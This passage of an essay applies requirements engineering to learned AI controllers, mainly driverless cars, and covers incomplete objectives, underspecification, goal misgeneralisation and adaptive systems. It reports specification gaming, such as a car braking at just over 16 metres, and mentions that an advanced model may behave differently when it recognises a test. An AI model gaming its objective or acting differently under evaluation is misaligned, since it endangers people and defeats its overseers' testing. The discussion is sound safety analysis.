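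Calling a network's output "pedestrian" can mislead. Jackson cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed only whether current was flowing to the electromagnet that moved the valve. Similarly, a detector's output shows that an image resembles those that annotators labelled "pedestrian". A designer who reads it as "a pedestrian is there" is making an unwritten domain assumption.

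### Searching for high scores

Programmers usually fill the gaps in an incomplete specification with common sense. They don't need to be told, for example, that a delivery robot should not block a kerb ramp. Training does not supply this common sense, so if blocking the ramp raises the score, training will tend to produce a controller that blocks it.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how much harm can result from gaps between a stated objective and what people want. In its model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. A designer gives a robot an objective that includes only J of the L attributes. The robot changes the world step by step, and its score on that objective approaches the highest value the resource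 constraint allows, or grows without bound if there is no highest value.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Whether people end up worse off depends on how they value the attributes. One of the paper's examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, and the objective mentions only revenue and engagement:

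| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End, if nothing can fall below 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete objective increases utility at first, so a designer who checked the results early would be pleased. Later, utility begins to fall while the score keeps rising.

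The second theorem concerns how bad the outcome can be. Suppose that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means pushing the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Then, given any incomplete objective that increases with the attributes it mentions, the robot eventually brings utility down to any chosen level, however low, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the closed and bounded condition is necessary for a guarantee this general.

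The car that learned to brake at just over 16 metres lost its safety margin by the mechanism the theorem describes, but on a small scale. The theorem assumes unlimited optimisation, and a car in a 30-second training run lacks the time and means to make the world arbitrarily bad.

Requirements engineers can partly answer this by pointing out that a requirement sets a limit rather than a quantity to maximise. But training still maximises something within the limits. If the car must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians, a policy rewarded for progress will tend to pass them at exactly 2 metres, where a small sensor error breaks the requirement. The limit therefore needs a safety margin, and anything nobody thought to set a limit for remains unprotected.

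Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider having the robot leave unchanged every attribute omitted from its objective. If the objective is suitably chosen, each gain in score is then also a gain in utility. This is hard to arrange because the omitted attributes may be numerous and unknown.

The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. At each revision, people choose the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. In the example, they start with revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, they are equally valuable at the margin and utility is as high as possible, so people should switch the robot off. Improvement is guaranteed only if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene, and does not obstruct them. People must also notice which attributes are suffering. In a simulator, engineers can easily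 intervene often enough because mistakes hurt nobody, and the loop of Bennaceur and colleagues, which revises requirements after failures, fits this remedy well. On public roads, each revision may require an accident.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a complete objective may not determine which policy training produces. Suppose every pedestrian in the simulator stands on a zebra crossing. A policy that brakes for people then earns the same reward in every run as one that brakes for zebra crossings. Researchers use the term underspecification when the training data and the score do not determine which of several policies will result. They use the term goal misgeneralisation when the resulting policy competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

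Learned models that perform almost identically on one test can still differ in conditions the test leaves out. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test images, the copies were all right about 76% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated images, they averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of more than 2 points.

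More recent work suggests that the choice of training objective matters. Suppose one simulated drive in 1,000 has a pedestrian away from any crossing. The policy that brakes only for crossings still succeeds in 99.9% of drives, so training that stops close to the best average score may well produce it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training that instead tries to minimise the largest regret. Regret is the difference between a policy's score in a situation and the best score possible there. The policy that brakes only for crossings has a large regret when a pedestrian is away from a crossing, however rarely that happens.

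"Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret" proves that a policy can learn the wrong goal when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret, which is the gap between the policy's score and the best achievable score. In experiments in small grid worlds, ordinary training on random layouts produced policies with the wrong goal. Methods based on regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy the theory calls for. They also need a simulator that includes the unusual situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. If all simulated pedestrians stand on crossings, a policy that stops for any pedestrian and one that stops only for pedestrians on crossings both have zero regret.

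A correct S is still useful. Specifications have always allowed more than one program, and any controller that meets a correct S in every situation where D holds will satisfy R. But success in training shows only that the policy meets S in the situations it encountered there. Written code shares this problem to some extent, but a programmer can read the code and check for a condition such as "if zebra crossing".

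Tests also provide little evidence of how an advanced AI model behaves in use if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

### A controller that changes its surroundings

Jackson warns that a new machine can change its surroundings and so make assumptions about them false. This applies to any controller, but learning adds a circularity. With written software, engineers can fix S first and then ask how people will react to it. A learned policy depends on its training data, the data depend on how people behave around cars, and that behaviour depends in part on the policy.

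Suppose that, in recordings of human drivers, 1% of people waiting at the kerb step out in front of an approaching car. A policy trained on these recordings stops for all but one in 10,000 of those who step out, so the car hits one person per million it passes at the kerb. After a few years, people have learned that these cars stop, and 10% of them step out. The car now hits ten people per million, although neither the policy nor its failure rate among those who step out has changed.

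If engineers retrain the controller on the new recordings, the car may become more cautious, which might encourage still more people to step out. The process may settle down, but the training procedure doesn't ensure this.

Regulators can limit the problem by keeping the controller fixed. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in use, and will at first approve only models that do not change after deployment. People can still adapt to a fixed controller, but engineers then have only changes in human behaviour to observe, and can compare how often people step out with the rate they assumed.

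Requirements engineers have also studied systems that adapt. In a theory that Kaindl and Ferdigg attribute to Jureta and colleagues, designers prepare several configurations, show that each satisfies the requirements, and add rules for switching between them when monitoring detects a problem. A car might have one configuration for streets where few people step into the road and another for streets where many do. This method suits safety-critical systems because it limits adaptation to choices that somebody has already checked, but it cannot help with a reaction that nobody prepared for.

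### Keep, extend or replace?

Kang and Shaw argue for keeping the framework because the supposedly new problems are mostly familiar. They say software engineers already work with components they cannot inspect, physical parts that behave unpredictably and systems without precise specifications. They also expect domain knowledge to be as important as before.

Kang and Shaw would give up strict correctness as the general goal and ask instead whether software is fit for its intended purpose, using specifications that are incomplete and change over time. They keep formal specification and proof for cases where failure has serious consequences and people exercise little oversight. A driverless car is such a case, but nobody can write the specification for its perception network. Kang and Shaw point to established ways of building reliable systems from unreliable parts, such as redundancy and run-time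 checks. These can address the problem if engineers can specify the checks, even when they cannot specify the network. One such check is an emergency brake that reacts to any large object in the lane.

*Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2020) extends the framework to hypothetical machines far more capable than people. Kaindl and Ferdigg illustrate the problem of giving such a machine the right goals with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. They see his mistake as a badly specified requirement. They think current theory can express limits on what a machine is able to do, such as confining it or shutting it down when a test detects danger. But they think it cannot yet express a machine that forms and changes its own goals, because the theory treats goals as belonging to the people who commission the system.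 They add that a perfect specification may be impossible, and that such a machine could create hazards without any of its functions failing.

That last point also applies to ordinary controllers, as the car on the wet road shows. Describing these controllers does not seem to require extending the theory to a machine's own goals. A braking policy may act as if its goal were to stop at zebra crossings, but engineers can describe this as behaviour that violates R.

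The case for replacement comes mostly from people who have to certify systems. Clavière and colleagues say the classical approach is inapplicable to neural network controllers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing aviation standards to a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. In *Origins of RE for AI*, Berry (2023) says his own rethinking came from "not-very-successful attempts" to fit AI into the traditional mould.

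These objections are convincing against the traditional method, in which engineers derive a complete S and programmers implement it. For a perception network or a policy trained on rewards, that method has no reliable substitute at the highest levels of criticality, so the draft aviation standard does not cover those levels. But the critics still need the distinctions between R, D and S. Clavière's group proves a requirement about collisions from a model of how aircraft move, so it uses R and D in Jackson's sense and drops only S. The draft standard starts from system requirements and returns to them after training.
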